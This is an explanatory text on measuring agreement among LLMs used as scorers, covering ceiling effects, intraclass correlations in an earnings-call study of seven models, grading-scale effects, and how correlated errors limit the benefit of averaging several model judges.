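If most essays get the highest possible score, the scores don't show which essay is best. This is a *ceiling effect*, and the same problem at the bottom of the scale is a *floor effect*. *Role modelling in the training of hospital-based medical specialists* follows a common convention of reporting such an effect when more than 15% of the scores are the highest or lowest possible.

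Suppose that two models each score 100 essays out of 10. Each gives a 10 to 95 essays and a 9 to the other five, but no essay gets a 9 from both. The models give identical scores to 90 essays and never differ by more than a point. Yet ICC(C,1) is −0.05, because the few differences between essays in one model's scores never match those in the other's.

The standard error of measurement is only 0.22 points in this example, but that doesn't prove that the models can judge the essays, because a ceiling leaves little room for errors. The limits of agreement are also misleading. They are ±0.6 points, but 10% of the differences lie outside them instead of the expected 5%, because the differences are far from normally distributed. Bland and Altman recommended checking for this with a histogram of the differences, and noted in 2003 that few researchers had used one. For LLM scores, a histogram of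 each model's scores is just as useful, since it shows a ceiling immediately.

### Two models that found no political risk

The earnings-call study by Boustanifar and Mansouri has an extreme floor effect. They asked seven models how much political risk each call revealed, and told them to return 0.00 if the text did not explicitly mention any political risk. Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen gave exactly 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls. The other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of the same calls.

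Models sometimes gave a zero even when they had noticed the relevant passage. In a call from November 2024, managers of the electronics retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 and cited the tariffs as the reason. Qwen also mentioned the tariffs in its justification, but scored the call 0.00 because it did not count them as significant political risk. The two models seem to have applied different definitions. A stricter definition isn't necessarily wrong, but a variable that is zero for nearly every company is useless for comparing them.

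Claude and Qwen must have given identical scores to at least 98% of the calls, which is almost perfect percentage agreement. An ICC between them would depend on the few calls with other scores. If both had given 0.00 to every call, the item and residual variances would both be zero, and the coefficient would be undefined.

Models like these also lower the ICC of a larger group. ICC(C,1) equals the average covariance between pairs of models (how far their scores rise and fall together) divided by the average variance of a single model's scores. A constant model has no variance and no covariance with any other model. With two constant models among seven, only 10 of the 21 pairs and 5 of the 7 variances are above zero, so the coefficient is

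$$\frac{10/21}{5/7} = \frac{2}{3}$$

of its value for the other five models alone. An ICC of 0.60 among the five would become 0.40 among the seven.

Boustanifar and Mansouri left the two models out of their analysis of political risk, which they call a conservative choice. It does avoid exaggerating the disagreement their paper is about. However, the results for the remaining five are better than a researcher choosing from all seven could expect, because two of the seven would have produced almost no usable data.

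### Scores out of 5, 10 and 100

The choice of scale might also affect agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this with twelve graduate students and six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small Mistral 7B. All scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could use fractions on every scale, so 3.7 out of 5 and 7.4 out of 10 would express the same judgement.

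| Scale | ICC among people | ICC among models | ICC between people and models | Average gap between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% of the scale |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

All the coefficients measure absolute agreement. The first two columns are most likely average-score coefficients, because the study describes them as the reliability of panels. Single models that agreed with one another at 0.944 would be nearly interchangeable, but on the 0–5 scale GPT-4o agreed with the people's mean at 0.82 and Mistral at only 0.60. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a coefficient of 0.944 for the average of six models corresponds to 0.74 for a single model. The third column compares the people's mean with the models' mean.

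The study concludes that 0–5 is the best scale overall and 0–10 consistently the weakest, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. With 150 items, the interval around a coefficient of 0.853 runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.89. The comparison between scales is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because the same items were used on each scale. The 0–5 scale also did best on only four of the six benchmarks.

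Much of the weak result for the 0–10 scale comes from the six male students. Their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the six women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale. Temperature mattered about as much as the scale. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78 depending on the temperature, a wider range than that between the three scales.

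The study has better evidence that scores on different scales are not interchangeable. It converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and calculated an ICC between them, this time for all the items in each benchmark. The average was 0.96 for moral dilemmas but 0.74 for answers to open-ended questions, where Mistral reached only 0.48. Some of this disagreement is probably run-to-run variation, because the models ran at a temperature of 1. Even so, a researcher who changes the scale halfway through a project can't assume that rescaling the old scores will make them comparable to the new ones.

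### Unlike tasks in one coefficient

Pooling different tasks can produce a high ICC even if agreement is low within each one. Suppose that two tasks both have an item variance of 0.25 and a residual variance of 1, so that the consistency coefficient is 0.20 for each. The average score is 2 for the first task and 8 for the second. In a pooled set with equal numbers of items from both, every item is 3 points above or below the overall mean because of its task, which adds 3² = 9 to the item variance:

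$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{0.25 + 9}{0.25 + 9 + 1} = 0.90$$

The coefficient almost entirely reflects the models' agreement that the second task gets higher scores. A task can also dominate a pooled coefficient if its items differ widely and the models agree well on them.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* calls this the "reliability illusion". The next table gives its results for each benchmark on the 0–5 scale. The panel coefficients are converted to those of a single rater because there were twice as many people as models, which raises the people's average-score coefficients.

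| Benchmark and task | Twelve people | Six models | One person | One model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity of a text | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| MoralChoice, responses to moral dilemmas | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA, truth of an answer | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MT-Bench, quality of an answer | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
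| SummEval, quality of a summary | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| All six together | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

One model has a pooled value of 0.74 but a value of 0.18 for summaries, so the pooled value would badly mislead a researcher who wants to use an LLM to grade summaries. The separate benchmark values are imprecise because each is based on only 25 items, but the models' agreement on MT-Bench and SummEval is also low on the other two scales.

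Agreement between people and models varies just as much. On the 0–5 scale it was 0.905 for STS-B, 0.891 for MoralChoice and 0.862 for ToxiGen, but between 0.517 and 0.582 for the other three benchmarks, so the pooled value of 0.853 is a poor summary of those three. MT-Bench had the lowest value, 0.517, even though the average gap between people and models was smallest there, at 8.5% of the scale, compared with 13.0% on ToxiGen. Agreement was probably lower on MT-Bench because its answers were of similar quality, while the texts in ToxiGen ranged from harmless to hateful.

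Similarity among the summaries cannot fully explain the models' low agreement, because people scoring the same 25 summaries agreed much better. Either the models disagreed about which summaries were good, or some models were much more lenient than others. The study does not report consistency coefficients, which would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Pooling can also lower the ICC. If one model scores summaries higher than another does but scores toxic texts lower, the two may still rank the items within each task similarly. In a pooled set, however, these opposite differences count as residual variance. Calculating a separate coefficient for each task avoids both problems.

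## Seven models scoring the same earnings calls

The earnings-call study by Boustanifar and Mansouri is the fullest application of these methods to different models. They calculated separate variance components for thirteen measures of the same texts, which shows how much agreement depends on what the models measure.

The texts come from 1,946 earnings calls that 501 companies in the S&P 500 index held in 2024. Boustanifar and Mansouri used only the managers' answers to analysts, which average about 3,900 words per call. The seven models were GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from Google, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Mistral Small from Mistral, DeepSeek's chat model, and Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba. All are inexpensive, because researchers who need this many scores rarely pay for the best models.

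Every model received the same prompts, at temperature zero and without web search or other tools. Each prompt included a definition of what to measure, a scale, and an instruction to use only the text. The model had to return a score, its confidence in that score from 0 to 1, and a short justification. Sentiment was scored from −1 to 1 and everything else from 0 to 1. A single prompt covered corporate culture and its five dimensions (innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork), so those six scores came from the same response.

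### How much of a score comes from the call

The variance components come from the same two-way calculation as in the example of three models and five items. The item share of the total variance is ICC(A,1). Boustanifar and Mansouri also report two coefficients from generalizability theory, G and Φ, which are ICC(C,7) and ICC(A,7) under other names. They don't report ICC(C,1), but it can be calculated from the shares. For sentiment it is 74.0 / (74.0 + 16.1), or 0.82.

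| Measure | Item share, ICC(A,1) | Model share | Residual share | ICC(C,1) | G, ICC(C,7) | Φ, ICC(A,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Climate risk | 58.5% | 10.1% | 31.4% | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Innovation | 52.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Political risk (five models) | 47.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 42.4% | 15.0% | 42.6% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
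| Corporate culture | 30.2% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Teamwork | 30.1% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Quality | 28.4% | 32.3% | 39.3% | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Management clarity | 25.5% | 29.1% | 45.4% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Respect | 20.6% | 45.9% | 33.4% | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
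| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

On average, differences between calls that the models agree on account for only about a third of the variation in a score. Ten of the thirteen measures have an ICC(A,1) below 0.5, which Koo and Li classify as poor. The variation splits about evenly between the three sources for corporate culture and teamwork, but not for most other measures.

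Uncertainty has a lower ICC(A,1) than political risk (0.21 versus 0.48) but a higher ICC(C,1). The models gave very different average scores for uncertainty but ranked managers fairly similarly. A researcher who ranks companies can therefore use the uncertainty scores about as well as the political risk scores, but one who reports the average level of uncertainty would get a very different answer with another model.

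For integrity, more than half of the variance comes from the models' different scoring levels, and the coefficient reaches only 0.31 even without it. Agreement on management clarity may be low partly because some models used very little of the scale. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile of Mistral's clarity scores are equal, so at least half of the calls received the same score.

For an average call, the standard deviation of the seven models' scores is 0.44 times the overall standard deviation for climate risk and 0.48 times for sentiment. The models therefore typically disagree slightly less about climate risk, but its ICC(A,1) is lower, at 0.59 compared with 0.74. Six of the seven models gave their lowest climate score to at least half of the calls, so many calls produced no disagreement. A minority produced large gaps, which strongly affect the ICC because variance squares them.

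The Spearman–Brown formula reproduces the published coefficients for the average of seven models. For sentiment, integrity and the specificity ratio, it gives

$$\frac{7 \times 0.740}{1 + 6 \times 0.740} = 0.95 \qquad \frac{7 \times 0.128}{1 + 6 \times 0.128} = 0.51 \qquad \frac{7 \times 0.039}{1 + 6 \times 0.039} = 0.22$$

The formula does not convert one average in the last row into the other. An ICC(A,1) of 0.344 would convert to 0.79, but the average in the table is 0.72. The difference arises because the formula rises steeply for low values and flattens out for high ones, so the worst measures lower the average more than the best ones raise it.

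At a benchmark of 0.80, the models' average score ranks calls reliably for ten of the thirteen measures, but the level of that score is reliable for only five. Management clarity falls 0.003 short of the benchmark for ranking, so the count of ten depends somewhat on where the benchmark is set.

### Why the counting task came out worst

The table includes two measures of specificity. For one, the models judged how specific the managers' answers were overall. For the other, the specificity ratio, they had to count every mention of a person, place, organisation, percentage, amount of money, date or duration, and divide the count by the number of words in the text. The rules covered details such as counting "$10 million" as one item. The ratio had the lowest agreement of all the measures, although Boustanifar and Mansouri had expected it to have the highest because it left the least room for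 interpretation.

Both parts of the calculation were wrong. The median number of items ranged from 12 for GPT to 100 for Gemini. A conventional language-processing program put the average ratio at 0.013, or about 50 items in a call of average length. The models still ranked the calls somewhat similarly by number of items, with an average rank correlation of 0.43.

The word totals were worse. DeepSeek and Qwen gave about a tenth of the true number of words, and GPT gave more than twice the true number. The average rank correlation between the models' totals was only 0.12, so the models barely agreed even on which calls were longer. DeepSeek's responses described dividing the number of characters by 4.5. That would give a reasonable estimate if the character count were right, but DeepSeek's totals were so far off that its character counts must have been wrong too.

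Wrong word totals can greatly change the ratio. If a call has 50 specific items and 3,900 words, the correct ratio is 0.013. If a model gave a total of 390 words, the ratio would be 0.128, and with 7,800 words it would be 0.006. The word totals alone can therefore make one model's ratio twenty times as high as another's, which helps explain why 68% of the variance is model variance.

Models of this generation were known to be poor at counting. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark that tests how precisely models handle the units of a text, found that they counted with an average accuracy above 60% in sentences of fewer than ten words. Accuracy fell below 20% beyond 75 words, and the managers' answers were about fifty times that length.

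When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the models' totals with the true word counts, the average rank correlation for the ratio rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The invented totals caused much of the disagreement, but 0.47 is still below the 0.54 for the general judgement of specificity. They conclude that explicit rules do not ensure agreement and may even reduce it. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on this particular rule, which required the models to count words, a task they could not do without tools. A researcher who wants such a ratio should have the model list the items and use an ordinary program to count the words and do the division.

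Of the 98 scores missing from the study, 68 were specificity ratios from Llama, whose lists of items reached the response length limit. The other 30 were culture scores that Mistral failed to produce because it got stuck repeating itself.

### Confidence that did not mark the better scores

The models' stated confidence varied little, so researchers could not easily use it to identify and discard doubtful scores. About 30% of all scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths had a confidence between 0.70 and 0.95.

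Boustanifar and Mansouri then compared pairs of models on the calls for which both were confident. The average rank correlation was 0.52 across all calls, 0.48 when both models were at or above their own median confidence, and 0.33 when both were in the top quarter of their own confidence.

The decline probably exaggerates the problem. The 0.33 figure covers only six of the thirteen measures, because the others had too little variation among the most confident scores. For climate and political risk, the models were most confident when they found no risk at all. With so many scores near zero, the intraclass correlation would fall even if the gaps between models did not grow. Comparing each model's confidence with its distance from the consensus of the seven gives better evidence. The average correlation between the two was −0.08, so a confident score was hardly closer to the consensus than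 a doubtful one.

### What the models may have known about the companies

The models could also have disagreed because their training data ended at different times. Although the prompts included an instruction to use only the text, a model trained on news from 2025 might score a 2024 call partly on how the company fared afterward. Gemini's training data extended to January 2025, after the last call in the sample. The data for GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral ended in 2023, and for DeepSeek and Qwen in mid-2024.

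If this knowledge caused the disagreement, models with similar cut-off dates should agree more. Across the 21 pairs of models, the correlation between the gap in dates and the level of agreement was 0.00. GPT and Mistral have the same cut-off month, October 2023, but their agreement with each other was 0.62, the same as their average agreement with Gemini.

DeepSeek allowed a more direct test because its cut-off fell within the sample period. If its sentiment scores had drawn on memorized share-price reactions to the earlier calls, they should have matched those reactions better before the cut-off than after. The correlation rose from 0.17 before the cut-off to 0.27 after it, just as it did for the five models whose cut-offs lay outside the period. Differences in knowledge therefore probably do not explain most of the disagreement.

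### Sentiment scores and lists of words

Finance researchers measured most of these qualities long before LLMs, usually by counting words. The standard measure of sentiment is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the length of the text. For management clarity, a program counts evasive phrases listed in a glossary. Boustanifar and Mansouri compared the average of the models' scores with these older measures.

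| Measure | Rank correlation between models | Rank correlation of their average with the older measure |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate culture | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Political risk | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Agreement between the models poorly predicts their agreement with the older measures, and not only for sentiment. Corporate culture has the lowest agreement between models (first column) but the highest agreement with the older measure (second column). For sentiment, none of the seven models stood out, as their individual correlations with the word list ranged only from 0.25 to 0.30.

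Unreliable model scores cannot explain the 0.29. In classical test theory, random error in two measures reduces the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{error-free}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

The average of the seven models' sentiment scores has a reliability of 0.97, and a word-counting program gives the same result every time, so correcting for measurement error would leave the correlation between them at 0.29. For management clarity, which has a reliability of 0.80, the correction raises the correlation only from 0.13 to 0.15. The models and the word lists must be measuring largely different things.

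The difference does not show which method is better. A word list would score "we reduced our losses" as negative because of its last word, while a model can score it as positive. But the models may share an error. Boustanifar and Mansouri recommend checking LLM scores against human coding.

### One run and seven models

The study has only one score for each combination of model, measure and call, so it cannot separate lasting model-by-item differences from run-to-run variation. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) lists unannounced provider updates among the causes of variation that remain at temperature zero. Run-to-run variation probably has a modest effect on the main result. About a third of the residual variance was random for the ENEM essays. If the same were true here, removing the random part would raise the average item share only from 34% to 39%. Using one prompt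 per measure, in contrast, can inflate the item share, because the item variance includes any effect of the prompt's wording that all seven models share.

The small number of models limits the precision of ICC(A,1) more seriously, because the model variance is estimated from only seven means. If the models were a random sample from a normally distributed population, the 95% confidence interval for the model variance would run from about 0.42 to 4.8 times the estimate. ICC(A,1) could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.79 for sentiment and from 0.06 to 0.33 for uncertainty. Sentiment would still be clearly more reliable than uncertainty, but the exact percentages may not hold for LLMs in general.

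The texts also limit how far the results apply, because they all come from large American companies in a single year. Including small or failing firms would probably increase the item variance and raise the coefficients.

### Two newer models

The seven models were old as well as inexpensive, so their disagreement might not persist in later models. To test this, Boustanifar and Mansouri used two models available in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to score a random sample of 250 calls on three of the measures. The table gives the rank correlations between the two models, and between each model and the older measure.

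| Measure | OpenAI and Google, older models | OpenAI and Google, newer models | OpenAI and older measure | Google and older measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.06 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.44 → 0.65 |

Only the specificity ratio shows a clear change. Sentiment had little room to improve, and the rise for management clarity is small enough to be due to chance with 250 calls. Based on the formula for pairs of items, the two companies' models now appear to put roughly 29% of pairs in opposite orders on the specificity ratio, down from 38%.

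The newer GPT and Gemini models' ratios are also more accurate. Both moved towards the older measure of specificity, which is close to a correct answer because it applies almost the same counting rule as the prompt. Their word totals ranged from about half the true number to the full number. Their item counts had a rank correlation of 0.75 with each other, compared with an average of 0.43 between pairs of the seven older models. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the older GPT and Gemini models may already have agreed better than the average pair.

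Neither of the newer models was its developer's best, though Boustanifar and Mansouri call them "frontier models". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists Terra as the middle of three models, at half the price of the flagship, Sol. Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship Pro model. The results therefore don't show how closely the strongest models would agree.

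The comparison also does not isolate the effect of newer models. The earlier Gemini was a Flash-Lite model, a cheaper line than Flash, so its replacement was from a higher class as well as newer. Boustanifar and Mansouri say they kept the settings the same, but according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model ignores the temperature setting. By default, it also reasons at a medium level before answering, as does Terra, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. GPT-4o mini has no reasoning step. Working through a text before answering could improve a count considerably, so some of the gain for the specificity ratio may come from reasoning rather than from a better grasp of the task.

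The newer results are all rank correlations, which ignore differences in level. Those differences were the largest source of variance in the specificity ratio among the older models. They have probably shrunk, because the newer models' word totals are between half and all of the true number. Errors of that size can make two ratios differ by a factor of about two, compared with about twenty before. A factor of two would still be far too large for a researcher who wants to know how specific managers' answers are, rather than whose answers are more specific.

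## Averaging several models, and the errors they share

Averaging is a common response when models disagree, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected gain in reliability. If a single model's scores have an ICC of 0.5, the mean of three models has an ICC of 0.75 and the mean of seven has 0.88. In the earnings-call study, the mean of seven models was far more reliable than a single model's score.

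| ICC of one model | Mean of three models | Mean of seven models | Models needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 4 |

A better prompt can therefore save a lot of money. If it raises the single-model value from 0.3 to 0.5, the researcher needs twelve fewer scores per item.

These coefficients show how close the mean rating is to the truth only if the models' errors are independent, meaning that when one model overrates an essay, the others are no more likely to overrate it too. Models trained on much the same texts may well violate this assumption.

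### An error that averaging does not remove

Suppose that 40% of the variance in a model's scores comes from true differences between the items, 30% from an error that all models share, such as scoring long essays too high, and 30% from errors that differ from model to model. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the ICC of a single model is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, because the shared error counts as item variance.

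Averaging ten models reduces the separate error from 0.30 to 0.03 and leaves the other two parts unchanged, so the variance of the mean is 0.73. Its reliability and its correlation with the truth are

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.30}{0.73} = 0.96 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.73}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40}{0.73}} = 0.74$$

The last column of the next table shows what the correlation would be if the whole 70% were truth.

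| Models averaged | ICC of the mean | Correlation with the truth | Correlation without shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Averaging helps, but no number of models can raise the correlation above √(0.40/0.70), or 0.76. The models' scores alone cannot show which of the last two columns applies.

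To find a shared error, the researcher needs reference scores, usually from people. Subtracting these from each model's scores leaves the model's errors, which can then be correlated between models. If the average error correlation is *r*, the mean of *k* models is as precise as the mean of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

models with independent errors. In the example, half of the error variance is shared, so *r* is 0.5. Ten models are then worth 1.8 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 1/*r*, or 2.

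### How strongly the errors of real models are correlated

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the reference. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

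The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison favours the best model, because Kohli could identify it only by using the reference answers. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

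Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7. A larger group doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three question collections in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2.

In Kohli's data, using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. A group containing the best model from each of the seven companies was equivalent to 1.9 independent models, slightly fewer than the 2.1 that the formula gives for seven average models.

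Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to pick the better of two answers. The table shows three groups that judged the same 400 pairs.

| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent models | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
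| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models make far fewer errors than the weaker ones, but their errors are more alike. Adding weaker models made the group's errors more independent but did not make its vote more accurate than that of the three alone. A high *k*<sub>eff</sub> is therefore not enough reason to choose a group.

The 0.56 may also be too high, because a wrong reference label makes models that answered correctly appear to share an error. If accurate models each got 5% of the pairs wrong, independently, and 4% of the labels were wrong, each model would seem 91% accurate and their errors would seem to correlate at 0.40. Hossain and colleagues report that reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their open models, but those models make so many real errors that a few bad labels affect the correlation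 much less.

Two earlier studies with more models found the same connection between accuracy and similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure works like kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies, so two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right.

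Goel and colleagues also found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A group of similar judges could therefore agree because they all overrate the same answers.

Errors on multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to errors in numerical scores. Kim and colleagues therefore also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own for 450 of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This result is the closest to essay grading, but it probably overstates how much error the models share, because when a single human rating is the reference, every model seems to overrate a résumé that the human underrated.

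### The lowest error rate a group can reach

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a limit for groups of models that answer yes-or-no questions. They assume that each model's success on a question depends on a hidden value,

$$Z = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi$$

where *U* is common to all models, ξ is different for each, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A model gives a wrong answer when its *Z* falls below a threshold, which is set so that the model is wrong at its usual rate ε. With very many models, the separate parts cancel out in the vote. The majority is then wrong whenever √ρ *U* alone is below the threshold, which happens with probability

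$$\text{error floor} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a value falls below a threshold. If each model is wrong on 20% of questions, the floor is 3% for ρ = 0.2, 13% for ρ = 0.55 and 19% for ρ = 0.9. Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 for twelve models on medical questions and 0.90 on the sentiment of film reviews. These figures are not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, because the hidden values correlate more strongly than the right and wrong answers they produce.

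The formula assumes that all models are equally accurate and equally similar, so it is only a rough guide for real groups. The medical results are still broadly consistent with it. The best combination, which had five models, had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with about 17% for the most accurate single model. Larger groups did worse, partly because Turkmen and colleagues had too little data to estimate how best to combine so many answers.

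Results from other tasks also show little benefit from voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested scoring tasks with ordered levels, which are closer to grading. The median of three LLMs never beat the most accurate judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, although the best judge again had the advantage of being picked after the results were known.

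### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Human raters can share errors too, so a fair test compares the models' agreement with agreement among people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five models scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had scored every answer. The task quality score covered requirements that a rater could check, while the scores for hallucinations (made-up content) and linguistic acceptability depended more on judgement.

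| Quality | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Model consensus and human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The first three columns are the published correlations. The last column corrects the third for unreliability, using the formula applied to the sentiment scores in the previous section, to estimate how the average of infinitely many models like these would correlate with the average of infinitely many people. On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with one another exactly as well as people did, yet the model and human consensuses correlate at only about 0.58. If the human consensus is the standard, this is worse than the limit of 0.76 in the invented example.

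The mean of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's score, so a model compared with that mean has an easier target than a person compared with one colleague. For task quality, using the mean instead of one person as the target raises the models' correlation with people from 0.42 to 0.52, which would put them above the 0.47 between two people. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore set one person aside and compared both that person and the models with the mean of the other two. They report the results as angles, and the correlations below are the cosines of those angles.

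| Quality | One model | Two models | Five models | Unlimited models, projected | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

For task quality, the mean of two models already does better than one person. Mukherjee and colleagues go too far in concluding that no number of models would match a person for the other two qualities, because the projected gaps are only 0.01 and 0.03, and the projection extends a curve based on five models. There is stronger evidence that averaging more models soon stops helping. Going from one model to five raises the correlations by 0.12 to 0.14, while going from five to an unlimited number would add less than 0.02.

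### Items that are hard for every model

Models' errors can correlate even if the models share no bias, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones wrong. Even if the models err independently on each question, their errors correlate at 0.21 over the whole set, because most errors fall on the hard questions. By the formula for *k*<sub>eff</sub>, ten such models count as only 3.4. Yet a vote of enough models would get every question right, because each model is right 55% of the time even on the hard ones.

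Researchers can adjust for difficulty with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and uses these to predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly. Researchers then subtract this prediction from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlate what is left between models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan did this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), using data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

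*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 395 models. Their median agreement beyond chance was 0.50 before adjusting for difficulty, and their median correlation was −0.02 afterward. Because these are different measures, difficulty may not explain the whole drop. In a new test with ten models, a small positive correlation of 0.07 remained after the adjustment.

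This method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models miss a question because they share a misconception, the method mistakenly classifies it as hard. For example, when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed almost uncorrelated, but a correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the items can account for any pattern of agreement. A correlation near zero after the adjustment is therefore weak evidence that the models' errors are independent.

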